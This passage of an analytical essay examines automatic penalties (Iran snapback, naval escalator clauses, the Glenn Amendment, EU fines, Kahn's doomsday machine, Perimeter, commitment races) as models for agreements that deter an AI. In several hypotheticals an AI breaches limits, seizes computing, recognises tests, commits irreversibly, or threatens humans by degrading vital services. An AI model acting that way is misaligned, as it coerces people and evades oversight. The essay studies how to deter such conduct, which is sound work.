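One defence of the delay is that a threat may be more useful before it is carried out. In July 2025 the E3 offered to extend the snapback provision, and so delay its use, if Iran resumed negotiations with the United States, met its obligations to the inspectors and addressed its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They kept the offer open during the 30 days. Davenport thought the deadline could add some urgency to the talks, but warned that pressure works best with a credible diplomatic way out, which the recent bombing had made hard to provide.

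The pressure led Iran and the IAEA to agree in Cairo on 9 September, 12 days after the letter, on how to resume cooperation. Russia considered this serious progress. But the agreement set Iran no deadlines, and nobody could have verified before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out. France's ambassador complained that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, which he called a minimal demand.

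The longer record is less favourable to the defence, because snapback was available throughout the years Iran was building up its stockpile. Without it, Iran might have gone further and built a weapon, but there is no way to know. Iranian officials also made their own threat, warning that a snapback could lead Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran signed the Cairo agreement only after the E3 had started the snapback countdown, when it could no longer rely on them to do nothing.

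South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, circulated the required draft on the tenth day. The Council voted on 19 September, and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* (2025) records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and abstentions from Guyana and South Korea. The draft had too few votes to pass, so no veto was needed to block it. On 26 September, a proposal by China and Russia to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count. The six resolutions came back into force at 8 pm in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT), as the E3 (2025) announced the next day.

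### Was the letter valid?

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

One of Russia's objections was that the E3 could not go to the Council before they had been through the deal's dispute procedure. Its foreign ministry statement, circulated in *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025), argued that the joint commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint of January 2020. The E3 replied that they had started the procedure then and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it. The British representative added that the resolution required only a participant's notification. The resolution's wording supports her, since it "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures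 but does not require them to do so before notifying the Council. Russia relied instead on the text of the deal, which the resolution had endorsed.

Iran and Russia also argued that the E3 had forfeited the right to complain by going along with the American sanctions and by keeping some of their own after October 2023, when the deal required them to end. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) described Iran's departures from the limits as proportionate remedies for these failures. The Iranian Mission to the UN later compared the E3's letter to the failed American one, although the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal and the E3 never had. Still, the resolution does not specify how far a participant can neglect its own promises before it loses the power to punish others. The same question could arise if a developer withheld the computing power it had promised an AI and then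 reported the AI for taking it.

The Iranian mission also argued that the votes of 19 and 26 September showed a lack of consensus about the letter. This argument is much weaker, because the negotiators designed the snapback for a divided Council, and the resolution requires agreement only to keep the sanctions off. But it had worked in 2020, when the Council's Indonesian president relied on a lack of consensus. In 2025 the South Korean president submitted the draft despite the objections, and most members accepted the result.

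### Who carries out the sanctions?

Once the sanctions were back, people again had to decide how to respond. The UN Secretariat accepted that the sanctions had returned, and restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* (2026). Russia called the Secretariat's position unlawful. Iran, China and Russia declared that every provision of Resolution 2231 had ended on 18 October, in a joint letter quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231* (2025). They also told the IAEA that its mandate to report under the resolution was over, in a message attached to their *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025).

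The committee, named after Resolution 1737 of 2006, exists again but hardly functions. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes it as blocked and without a chair. In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. They also rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts, which is meant to investigate violations and report them to the Council. The committee's members must appoint the panel by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they had not done so a year after the snapback. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members supported the resolution. The mandate expired nine days later.

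Snapback restored the old resolutions exactly as they were, including an expert panel that needed an affirmative vote to continue. China and Russia could therefore use their vetoes to keep the UN from checking whether anyone obeyed the sanctions, even though they could not stop the sanctions from returning. If an automatic response depends on a monitor, an inspector or a list of targets, each of these also needs to be in place by default, without a new vote, or an opponent can block the response there.

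The sanctions now depend on governments choosing to apply them. *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (Arab News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 eight states, including the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Bahrain, called on all UN members to apply them. According to VOA, the United States accuses Russia of openly breaking the sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported on 1 October that Washington began to seek such a body after the veto. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bind every member state.

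Even full enforcement might have done Iran fairly little harm. Davenport expected the snapback to have a small economic effect, because the American sanctions of 2018 had already ended nearly all of the trade that the deal allowed. In the earlier formula, the United States had imposed much of the loss *L* before Iran breached the deal, which left less to threaten it with afterwards. The returning bans on arms transfers, missile work and uranium enrichment added to the loss, but these measures depend most on the cooperation of states such as Russia.

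Iran has responded by rejecting the sanctions and keeping inspectors away from key sites. According to the British ambassador, Iran has more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA cannot verify the size, composition or location of its enriched stockpile. The snapback did not cause all of this, since Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors before the E3 sent their letter. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the war that followed makes any effect of the sanctions even harder to isolate.

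## Do other treaties and laws carry out their automatic consequences?

Few treaties contain anything like the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets the general rules on breach, leaves the response to the injured party. A material breach, one that repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, gives the other side grounds to end or suspend the treaty, but the treaty stays in force until someone uses those grounds.

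The convention's procedure can take years. Under the text published by the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, the injured party must notify the others in writing of what it intends to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, unless the case is especially urgent. If the accused state objects, the parties have 12 months to settle the matter, after which any of them may call for a conciliation commission. Appointing its five members can take four months, and the commission then has a year to report. The dispute can last about 28 months after the objection, and the report is not binding.

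Termination is also a poor remedy for a breach by an AI, because ending a treaty releases every party, including the violator. If a developer ended an agreement because its AI had exceeded a computing limit, the agreement would no longer limit the AI's computing, and the developer would gain only the freedom to use measures the agreement had ruled out. Suspension is a better model, because the parties to a suspended treaty must avoid anything that would obstruct its resumption. By analogy, a developer that suspended an AI's own projects would have to keep the work intact while it investigated the alleged breach.

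A treaty's own provisions for a breach override the convention's, so negotiators can write a faster response. Between the world wars, the naval powers put automatic or nearly automatic changes into two treaties, although they were mainly worried about countries that had not accepted the limits.

### The naval escalator clauses

The London treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, Japan and the United States. It included what became known as an escalator clause (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). One of the three could exceed a limit if it believed that new ships built by a country other than these three affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

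In July 1936 Britain announced that it would use the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936) reports that the United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep an extra 40,000 tons, and that Japan, which did not have enough old destroyers, would keep 11,059 tons of them and 15,598 tons of submarines. The American government suggested that Japan invoke the clause in its own right. According to a memorandum by the State Department officials Turner and Dooman, Japan was prepared to do so and pointed to a further British use of the clause for four cruisers. The parties had written the clause to deal with countries outside the treaty, but they were now citing each other's use of it to justify their own.

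Britain, France and the United States signed the next London treaty in March 1936, and one of its consequences was automatic. The treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 had not accepted 14 by 1 April 1937 (NavWeaps, transcript of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Japan, one of those parties, declined on 27 March, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the higher limit applied within days.

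In a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States asked the other naval powers to keep to 14 inches anyway. Japan refused again in June, unwilling to give up what the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) called "the advantages of liberty and secrecy". The Americans then put 16-inch guns on the two battleships they were building. The automatic consequence took effect as written, but it did not deter Japan, because it only allowed other countries to have bigger guns and Japan wanted bigger guns itself.

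The 35,000-ton limit on battleships did not change automatically. If a country outside the treaty built a larger ship, a party could give notice, consult the others for three months and then exceed the limit as far as it thought its security required. In early 1938 Britain received reports that Japan was building such ships and asked for an assurance that they were false, which Japan refused to give. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain decided that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct, and it began the procedure. An agreement with an AI could use the same presumption and treat a blocked inspection as a trigger.

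On 30 June 1938 the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. The three governments responded on schedule, but nearly eight months after that work had started, and the new limit still did not allow them to build a ship of that size.

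### The Glenn Amendment

The Glenn Amendment, a US law on nuclear proliferation, carried a harsher penalty. If the president determined that a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers had detonated a nuclear device, he had to impose sanctions "forthwith" (Grimmett 2001, *Nuclear Sanctions*). The sanctions ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, stopped American banks from lending to the country's government, and required the United States to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. The president could delay them once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, but could not waive them without Congress. The law contained no procedure for ending them.

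India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton ordered the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 May, and he ordered sanctions on 30 May. Each decision took only two days because both countries had announced their tests, so the US government didn't have to detect them or work out who was responsible. Carrying out the sanctions took longer because nobody had ever used the law. The government had no regulations for it, and the agencies needed until 18 June to announce an overall plan. Regulators had particular trouble with the ban on bank loans, partly because the Indian state was so involved in the country's banks.

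By then Congress was already reconsidering the sanctions. Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of American white wheat, and American farmers could not take part in its July auction without export credit. Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* reports that the Senate skipped the usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt farm credits. The exemption became law on 14 July, the day before the bidding closed. One senator had complained that the lost sales would affect Topeka but not Islamabad.

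In October 1998 Congress allowed Clinton to waive many of the other sanctions on India and Pakistan for a year. When he eased them, the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) credited both countries with "positive steps". Congress made the waiver power permanent in October 1999, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

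Pakistan even gained from the retreat. An older law, the Pressler Amendment, banned most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that it did not possess a nuclear device. President George H. W. Bush could not certify this in October 1990, so the aid stopped. Nobody had to accuse Pakistan of anything, because the ban applied without a certificate. A developer could similarly make an AI's extra computing depend on regular proof that the AI was keeping the agreement. But the 1999 law also let the president waive the Pressler Amendment's ban. Only 17 months after its tests, Pakistan was therefore better off under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990, according to the Arms Control Association account.

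### Fines and spending cuts

The European Union tried to make its budget fines harder to block. Under rules adopted in 2011, a eurozone country that failed to act against an excessive deficit faced a fine of 0.2% of its annual output. The European Commission would recommend the fine, which would take effect unless a qualified majority of finance ministers rejected it within ten days. This procedure, called reverse-majority voting, relies on the same kind of default as the snapback.

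In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. A full fine would have cost Spain about €2 billion, but the rules let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if the country gave good reasons or economic conditions were exceptional. Both countries asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. Ministers who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation, and in August the zero fines took effect. The voting rule made a lenient recommendation as hard to overturn as a severe one. In an agreement with an AI, a default in favour of "the penalty that the safety team recommends" would have the same weakness.

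In 2024 the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05% of output for every six months, after the Commission argued that smaller penalties would be easier to use.

The American budget sequester was a penalty meant to be unpleasant enough to force a deal, and its designers did not expect to use it. In August 2011 Congress set up a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic spending cuts would begin in January 2013, half of them in defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half in other programmes. The cuts exempted Social Security and Medicaid but otherwise left little room to choose what to spare.

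The committee gave up in November 2011. Most Republicans would not accept the tax rises that Democrats demanded in return for cuts to social programmes. Both parties disliked the sequester, but each preferred it to the other's terms, so the threat of it did not force a deal. President Obama promised to veto any attempt to simply cancel the cuts. Congress postponed them by two months, and on 1 March 2013 Obama ordered cuts of $85 billion for the rest of the budget year.

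The sequester went ahead because stopping it required a new law that both parties supported. The parties agreed to ease the cuts once they hurt people who could complain loudly. In April the aviation authority began sending air traffic controllers home without pay, flights ran late, and within a week Congress passed a law that let the authority move money to keep them at work. Four budget deals between 2013 and 2019 then raised the spending limits.

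### If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies have made similar promises about their own models. In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability and promises a particular response if a model reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. These commitments test whether a developer carries out a costly response that it chose in advance, although a model can reach a threshold without breaching any agreement.

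Anthropic and OpenAI both carried out automatic consequences in their own safety policies in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security and stricter limits on use once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it applied the protections. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework. In both cases uncertainty was enough to trigger the response, which allowed the company to release its product.

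The companies also weakened some of their terms. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating persuasion as a category that could trigger safeguards. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

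In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, it withdrew the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it added public safety goals and regular risk reports.

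Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it was foreseeable in 2023, when the company already had competitors. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because a pause is easiest to promise when it is far away. A developer that promised to cut off a valuable AI after a breach would face the same competitors and could also revise its own policy.

### Who changed the rules

| Case | Did the threat deter? | Did the response follow? | Who changed the rule? |
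|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch gun limit, 1937 | No, Japan refused it | Yes, by itself | Nobody, though the US tried to keep the old limit |
| 35,000-ton limit, 1938 | No | Yes, after three months of talks | The treaty's members |
| Glenn Amendment, 1998 | Not India or Pakistan | Yes, within days | Congress, which let presidents waive it |
| EU deficit fines, 2016 | Not Spain or Portugal | No, the fines were zero | The EU, in 2024 |
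| Budget sequester, 2013 | No | Yes, two months late | Congress, before and after the cuts |
| AI companies' commitments | No opponent to deter | Yes for some models in 2025 | The companies |

The automatic responses usually happened when stopping them would have required a new law or agreement. The EU fines failed because one body could set the amount at zero, even though a blocking majority was hard to assemble. Automatic rules were better at starting a penalty than at keeping it in place. Congress took about two months to soften each of its two penalties, starting with the parts that hurt American farmers and air passengers.

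An AI that expects this will discount the penalty. In the earlier example with a slow response, humans had to threaten a loss of about 69 to deter a breach. Suppose they threaten 100, but the AI expects them to lift the penalty after it has lost 50. A breach is then worth 37 to the AI and compliance only 20, so the AI breaches, even though it is certain the penalty will begin.

The target of a penalty may also have supporters among the people who can lift it. By mid-1999, the group of lawmakers who promoted good relations with India had 115 members, more than a quarter of the House of Representatives. An AI with many paying users would have similar supporters, whether or not it asked for their help. This is a reason to prefer responses that do little harm to bystanders, since fewer people would press to lift them.

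### Deterrence that leaves no trace

Apart from the companies' promises, the table includes only cases in which deterrence failed, so it isn't evidence that automatic penalties rarely deter. The violations that Koch and colleagues studied are skewed in the same way.

Suppose 100 governments consider building a nuclear weapon. The threat of sanctions deters 80 of them, and sanctions later stop two of the other 20. A list of sanctions cases would show two successes and 18 failures, even though the threat had deterred most of the governments. The list would look the same if the threat had deterred nobody and only 20 governments had ever considered a weapon.

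Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tries to tell these possibilities apart by looking at countries that never became sanctions cases as well as those that did. Miller uses data from 1950 to 2000 to compare states that depended heavily on the United States with states that did not. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of nuclear sanctions credible by writing it into law, and the United States began to use such sanctions regularly. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred dependent states from starting them, and that only insulated, inward-looking regimes have started one. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject largely accept the argument in a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

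This is the best evidence here for fixing a penalty in advance, but it does not isolate the effect of making the penalty automatic. The United States became more willing to use sanctions around the time it passed these laws, and either change could have influenced a government that depended on it. Miller's result also depends on the target still having something to lose. Earlier American sanctions had left Pakistan, and later Iran, with less to lose. In Pakistan's case, sanctions under the Pressler Amendment had already cut off most of its aid.

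A developer could measure deterrence more directly than a historian can. It could place copies of the same AI in test situations where they would seem to gain from a breach, tell half of them about the automatic response, and count the breaches in each group. Unlike records of real breaches, this comparison would include the AIs that the threat had deterred. But if the copies recognised the test, they might behave well in both groups, and the threat would seem to make no difference.

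## What does the logic of the doomsday machine teach?

If people keep softening automatic penalties, one answer is a penalty that nobody can soften. In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this idea to its extreme by imagining a machine that would carry out the largest possible threat without human help. He concluded that such a machine would be unacceptable.

### Kahn's machine

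Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, supposes that $10 billion would buy a device able to destroy the earth. The device is thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer that monitors sensors all over the United States for an attack. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode there, the computer sets off the device.

An opponent could do plenty of harm without dropping five bombs, so Kahn adds a second design, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer monitors world affairs, and the United States publishes a "Soviet Criminal Code" of forbidden acts. If the computer detects any of them, it blows up the world. The response is automatic and has no override, but the United States has imposed the rules without Soviet agreement.

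Kahn then judges both machines by six properties that a deterrent should have:

| Property | Kahn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Very hard to destroy, simple, and free of human doubts |
| Persuasive | Even a simple-minded opponent would understand it |
| Cheap | Probably, compared with existing forces |
| Not prone to accidents | Better than complex missile forces, but still not good enough |
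| Controllable | No |

The doomsday machine cannot be stopped, partly because the signal that triggers it travels faster than the shock wave of an attack. Neither pity nor enemy threats can prevent it from responding. The humans in the earlier game lacked this kind of commitment, since they preferred to let a breach pass.

The doomsday machine is not controllable enough, because deterrence may fail or the computer may make a mistake. Kahn wrote that a failure "will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically". He thought that giving the final decision to a person would not solve this, because no country would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over everyone else. He therefore objected to the size of the response as well as to its being automatic, and a human override would address only part of his objection.

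An automatic response that is rarely triggered by mistake can still do more harm on average than one that often is, if each mistake is much worse. Suppose a device would permanently destroy an AI's data centre, doing 100,000 units of harm, and fires by mistake once in a thousand years. A protective suspension does 10 units of harm and is triggered by mistake once a year. Mistakes by the device do an average of 100 units of harm a year, compared with 10 for the suspension.

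According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a digest of Kahn's books, Kahn reported that most people would make a similar choice, preferring a force that a clever attack could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of starting a war by accident. Senior officers and officials also rejected the doomsday machine when Kahn described it to them. Some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, did not, and Kahn thought they had concentrated too much on making deterrence effective. The designers of a response to an AI could easily make the same mistake.

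### The race to publish

Kahn's other main objection was that the Soviet Union would rush to build a machine of its own. An excerpt from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, reprinted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes "a rather hectic race" to publish a criminal code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

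The winner of this race would still be in danger. Kahn thought no useful line could cover every provocation without ambiguity, and the first difference of interpretation would end the world. Diplomats could argue for weeks over whether the American snapback letter in 2020 was valid, but Kahn's computer would have to settle such a question at once.

A huge threat may also fail to deter small offences. In a magazine article from the same year, Kahn argued that threats of world annihilation are not credible against anything less than a direct attack, particularly if the challenge is ambiguous. An AI might similarly doubt that its developer would destroy a data centre over a few minutes of extra computing. A fully automatic device could remove that doubt, but it would also commit the developer to destroying the data centre for such a small breach.

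### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something that resembles Kahn's machine. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. The known part of the system is a set of command rockets that would fly over the country after a nuclear attack and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The system was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the Soviet leaders.

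Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, described the conditions for its use. First, a senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors. If it found them, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the links had failed, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, there were three of these officers.

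On this account, the machine determined who had the authority to decide, and people still had to launch the rockets. But several well-placed sources disagree. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with former Soviet officials, including Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. In December 1992 he said that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets, without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was normally switched off.

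The American analyst Bruce Blair reached a similar conclusion from talking to the Russian scientists who had developed the system. The Independent reported his account of a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence observed two Soviet missile launches 40 minutes apart. One was a communications rocket and the other a missile fired by remote control.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted this in September 1993. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who later described the trigger as real. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, also said the Soviet military had considered an automatic trigger and dropped it as too dangerous.

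Both groups could be partly right, because the rockets and the trigger are separate. The 1984 test suggests that a rocket could relay a launch order, but not that sensors could give one. Later accounts, including Blair's own, mostly describe the system as semi-automatic. That seems more likely, though nobody has published evidence that settles it.

The Soviet military also had a reason to want a machine without a crew. Danilevich says in *Cold War Interviews*, part of the same collection, that "you might not find the man who will press that button". In 1972 he had stood near the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev during an exercise that included launching three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise. Three officers in a bunker might hesitate too, which would make a mistaken launch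 less likely but also make retaliation less certain.

But a human crew is not always much of a safeguard. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND and drafted American nuclear war plans, argues that the United States and Russia each have a real doomsday machine made of people as well as electronics. In *Omnicide*, he includes training, discipline and doctrine among its parts. People who have drilled for years to act within minutes of a warning may add little judgment. The same could happen to a duty engineer who has to approve hundreds of automatic suspensions of an AI.

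### Why keep it secret?

A device cannot deter an opponent who does not know it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before announcing it, and an attack ordered by a rogue American commander sets it off. The machine is as dangerous as Kahn's, but it cannot deter the attack because it is still secret.

The Soviet government nevertheless said very little about Perimeter, and most of what outsiders know came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. The government did understand that publicizing a threat could deter an attack. Danilevich recalled that it had openly promised a full-scale response to any limited American strike on Soviet territory, to frighten the Americans out of trying one. Perimeter may therefore have had a purpose other than deterrence.

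According to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leaders. Korobushin said that satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but radar could confirm the attack only about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leaders could spend over ten minutes deciding. If they waited for proof, they might be dead before they could respond. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

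If Yarynich is right, the automatic part of the system gave people more time to think, and keeping it secret did not make it less effective. But the system could also fail in a new way. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could begin.

A protective suspension could calm an AI's developer in much the same way. An official who gets a doubtful alarm and fears that the AI will soon be out of reach has a reason to do something drastic. That reason is much weaker once a suspension is in force. Unlike deterrence, this benefit does not depend on what the AI knows or believes, but the official must trust the suspension.

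### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling explained why threats need commitment, but he also described a way to threaten a disaster without promising to cause it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines two people in a boat. If one says he will tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so the other has a reason to row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

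Such a threat can deter even if the chance is small. Take an AI that gets 100 from a successful breach and 20 from compliance, and would lose 900 in a disaster. If a breach brings a risk *q* of disaster, it is worth

100(1 − *q*) − 900*q* = 100 − 1,000*q*

This is less than 20 once *q* exceeds 8%, so a higher risk isn't needed to deter this AI. Suppose the humans would lose 100 in the disaster and 10 by letting the breach pass. They would never choose certain disaster over letting the breach pass. But a 9% risk of disaster is an average loss of only 9, so they could sensibly take it if it made the AI stop. A false trigger would also bring a 9% risk of disaster instead of a certain one.

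Kahn disliked doomsday machines but shared part of this view. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn suggests that a small but certain punishment may be the better deterrent for a criminal, and "a small risk of utter destruction" for a nation. It is unclear whether an AI would respond more like the criminal or the nation. An AI that simply maximised an average, as in the formula, would treat a 10% chance of losing 900 the same as a certain loss of 90.

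A risk that grows with time also gives the violator a reason to stop after a breach has begun. If the chance of disaster is 1% for every hour that the breach continues, it reaches about 21% after a day, and an AI that withdraws after two hours avoids most of that risk. Kahn's machine gives the violator no reason to stop once the computer has detected the first forbidden act, because stopping can no longer prevent the disaster.

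However, this takes time that the humans may not have. At 1% an hour, the total risk passes 8% only after more than eight hours, so an AI with a breakout time of six hours would still gain by breaching. The humans would have to start with a larger risk, which would bring them closer to the doomsday machine. It's also hard to see where the risk would come from. A nuclear crisis is dangerous by itself, since frightened people can make mistakes and complicated equipment can fail. A developer would probably have to create the danger on purpose, for example by drawing lots every hour to decide whether to delete the AI's work, and would then need a commitment to obey the result.

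In an agreement with an AI, a gradual response may be more useful than a random one. Kahn recommended that a commander with an ambiguous radar warning take temporary measures to protect his forces, and wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. But he warned that the other side might see these measures, mistake them for preparations to attack, and take measures of its own, until neither side could stop. An AI that suddenly loses some of its access might likewise conclude that its developer is about to switch it off. The developer should therefore explain to the AI in the agreement what a suspension of access means and how it ends.

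### Commitment races

The race to publish a criminal code is an early example of the commitment races problem, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019. Each party gains by committing before the other does, so both hurry and may make incompatible commitments.

Suppose that humans and an AI have 100 units of computing power to share. If neither makes a commitment, they take 50 each. Either can commit to refusing any deal that gives it less than 60, and if the other sees this in time, it does best to accept 40. If both commit at once, there is no deal and both get nothing:

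| | AI waits | AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans wait** | 50 each | Humans 40, AI 60 |
| **Humans commit** | Humans 60, AI 40 | Nothing for either |

If neither side can see what the other is doing, neither can safely choose the same move every time. Let *c* be the chance that the other side commits. Committing is worth 60(1 − *c*) and waiting is worth 50(1 − *c*) + 40*c*. These are equal when *c* is 20%. If both sides commit with that probability, they clash 4% of the time and average 48 each, less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

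Milder penalties do not remove the problem. If a clash left each side with 30, both would commit half the time and clash in a quarter of cases, and their average payoff would fall to 45. A clash would be much less harmful, but each side would have less reason to avoid one. This is an argument against relying on mild penalties alone, though most people would still prefer frequent small losses to an occasional catastrophe.

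In this race, a party may also do better to commit before it learns whether the other has, because learning of the other's commitment would give it a reason to give in. A legislature may take months to adopt a rule, while an AI might need only seconds to hand a task irrevocably to a program. If both started at the same time, the AI would usually commit first and the humans would get 40.

Committing first helps only if the other side believes the commitment. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's essay, is mainly about AIs dealing with one another, but it gives reasons to doubt that they would be more credible than people. Programs like FairBot can trust each other because they can read each other's code, but systems produced by large training runs may be as opaque as brains. They also lack the shared evolutionary history that helps humans judge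 one another's honesty. An AI might later redesign itself to be easier to read, but it could already have set something up elsewhere that the redesign would not reveal.

The essay also argues that cooperative promises should be easier to make credible than threats. Checking a commitment often takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper would also struggle to hire a lawyer to write a contract binding him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they are well suited to destructive threats but not to complicated trades. An AI that wanted to threaten humans would therefore have a reason to build something like Kahn's machine.

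An AI might not need to threaten everything at once. Kahn imagined a nation that lowered the earth's temperature by five degrees a year, using a process that only it could reverse. The nation could show its resolve gradually, without committing suicide, until the other powers gave in. An AI that controlled a vital service could do something similar by degrading the service a little each day.

An AI's speed is another reason for humans to set their response before deploying the AI. The agreement could also treat any attempt by the AI to build an irreversible device as a breach. This resembles the first paragraph of Kahn's criminal code, and an AI might find it just as provocative. But an agreement has an advantage over two separately published codes, because the parties can compare their rules and remove contradictions before either set takes effect. They could also agree not to add other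 automatic responses without telling each other. If humans can't check the AI's commitments, though, they may not believe a real one and may trigger the clash.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which concerns deterrence between states. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Every state can expect this response, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

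In Schelling's terms, a state's promise to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is partly a warning, because a state that expected the superintelligence to leave it defenceless would want to stop the project whether or not it had promised to. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after the attack it was supposed to deter, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the state that wants to keep the balance must strike first.

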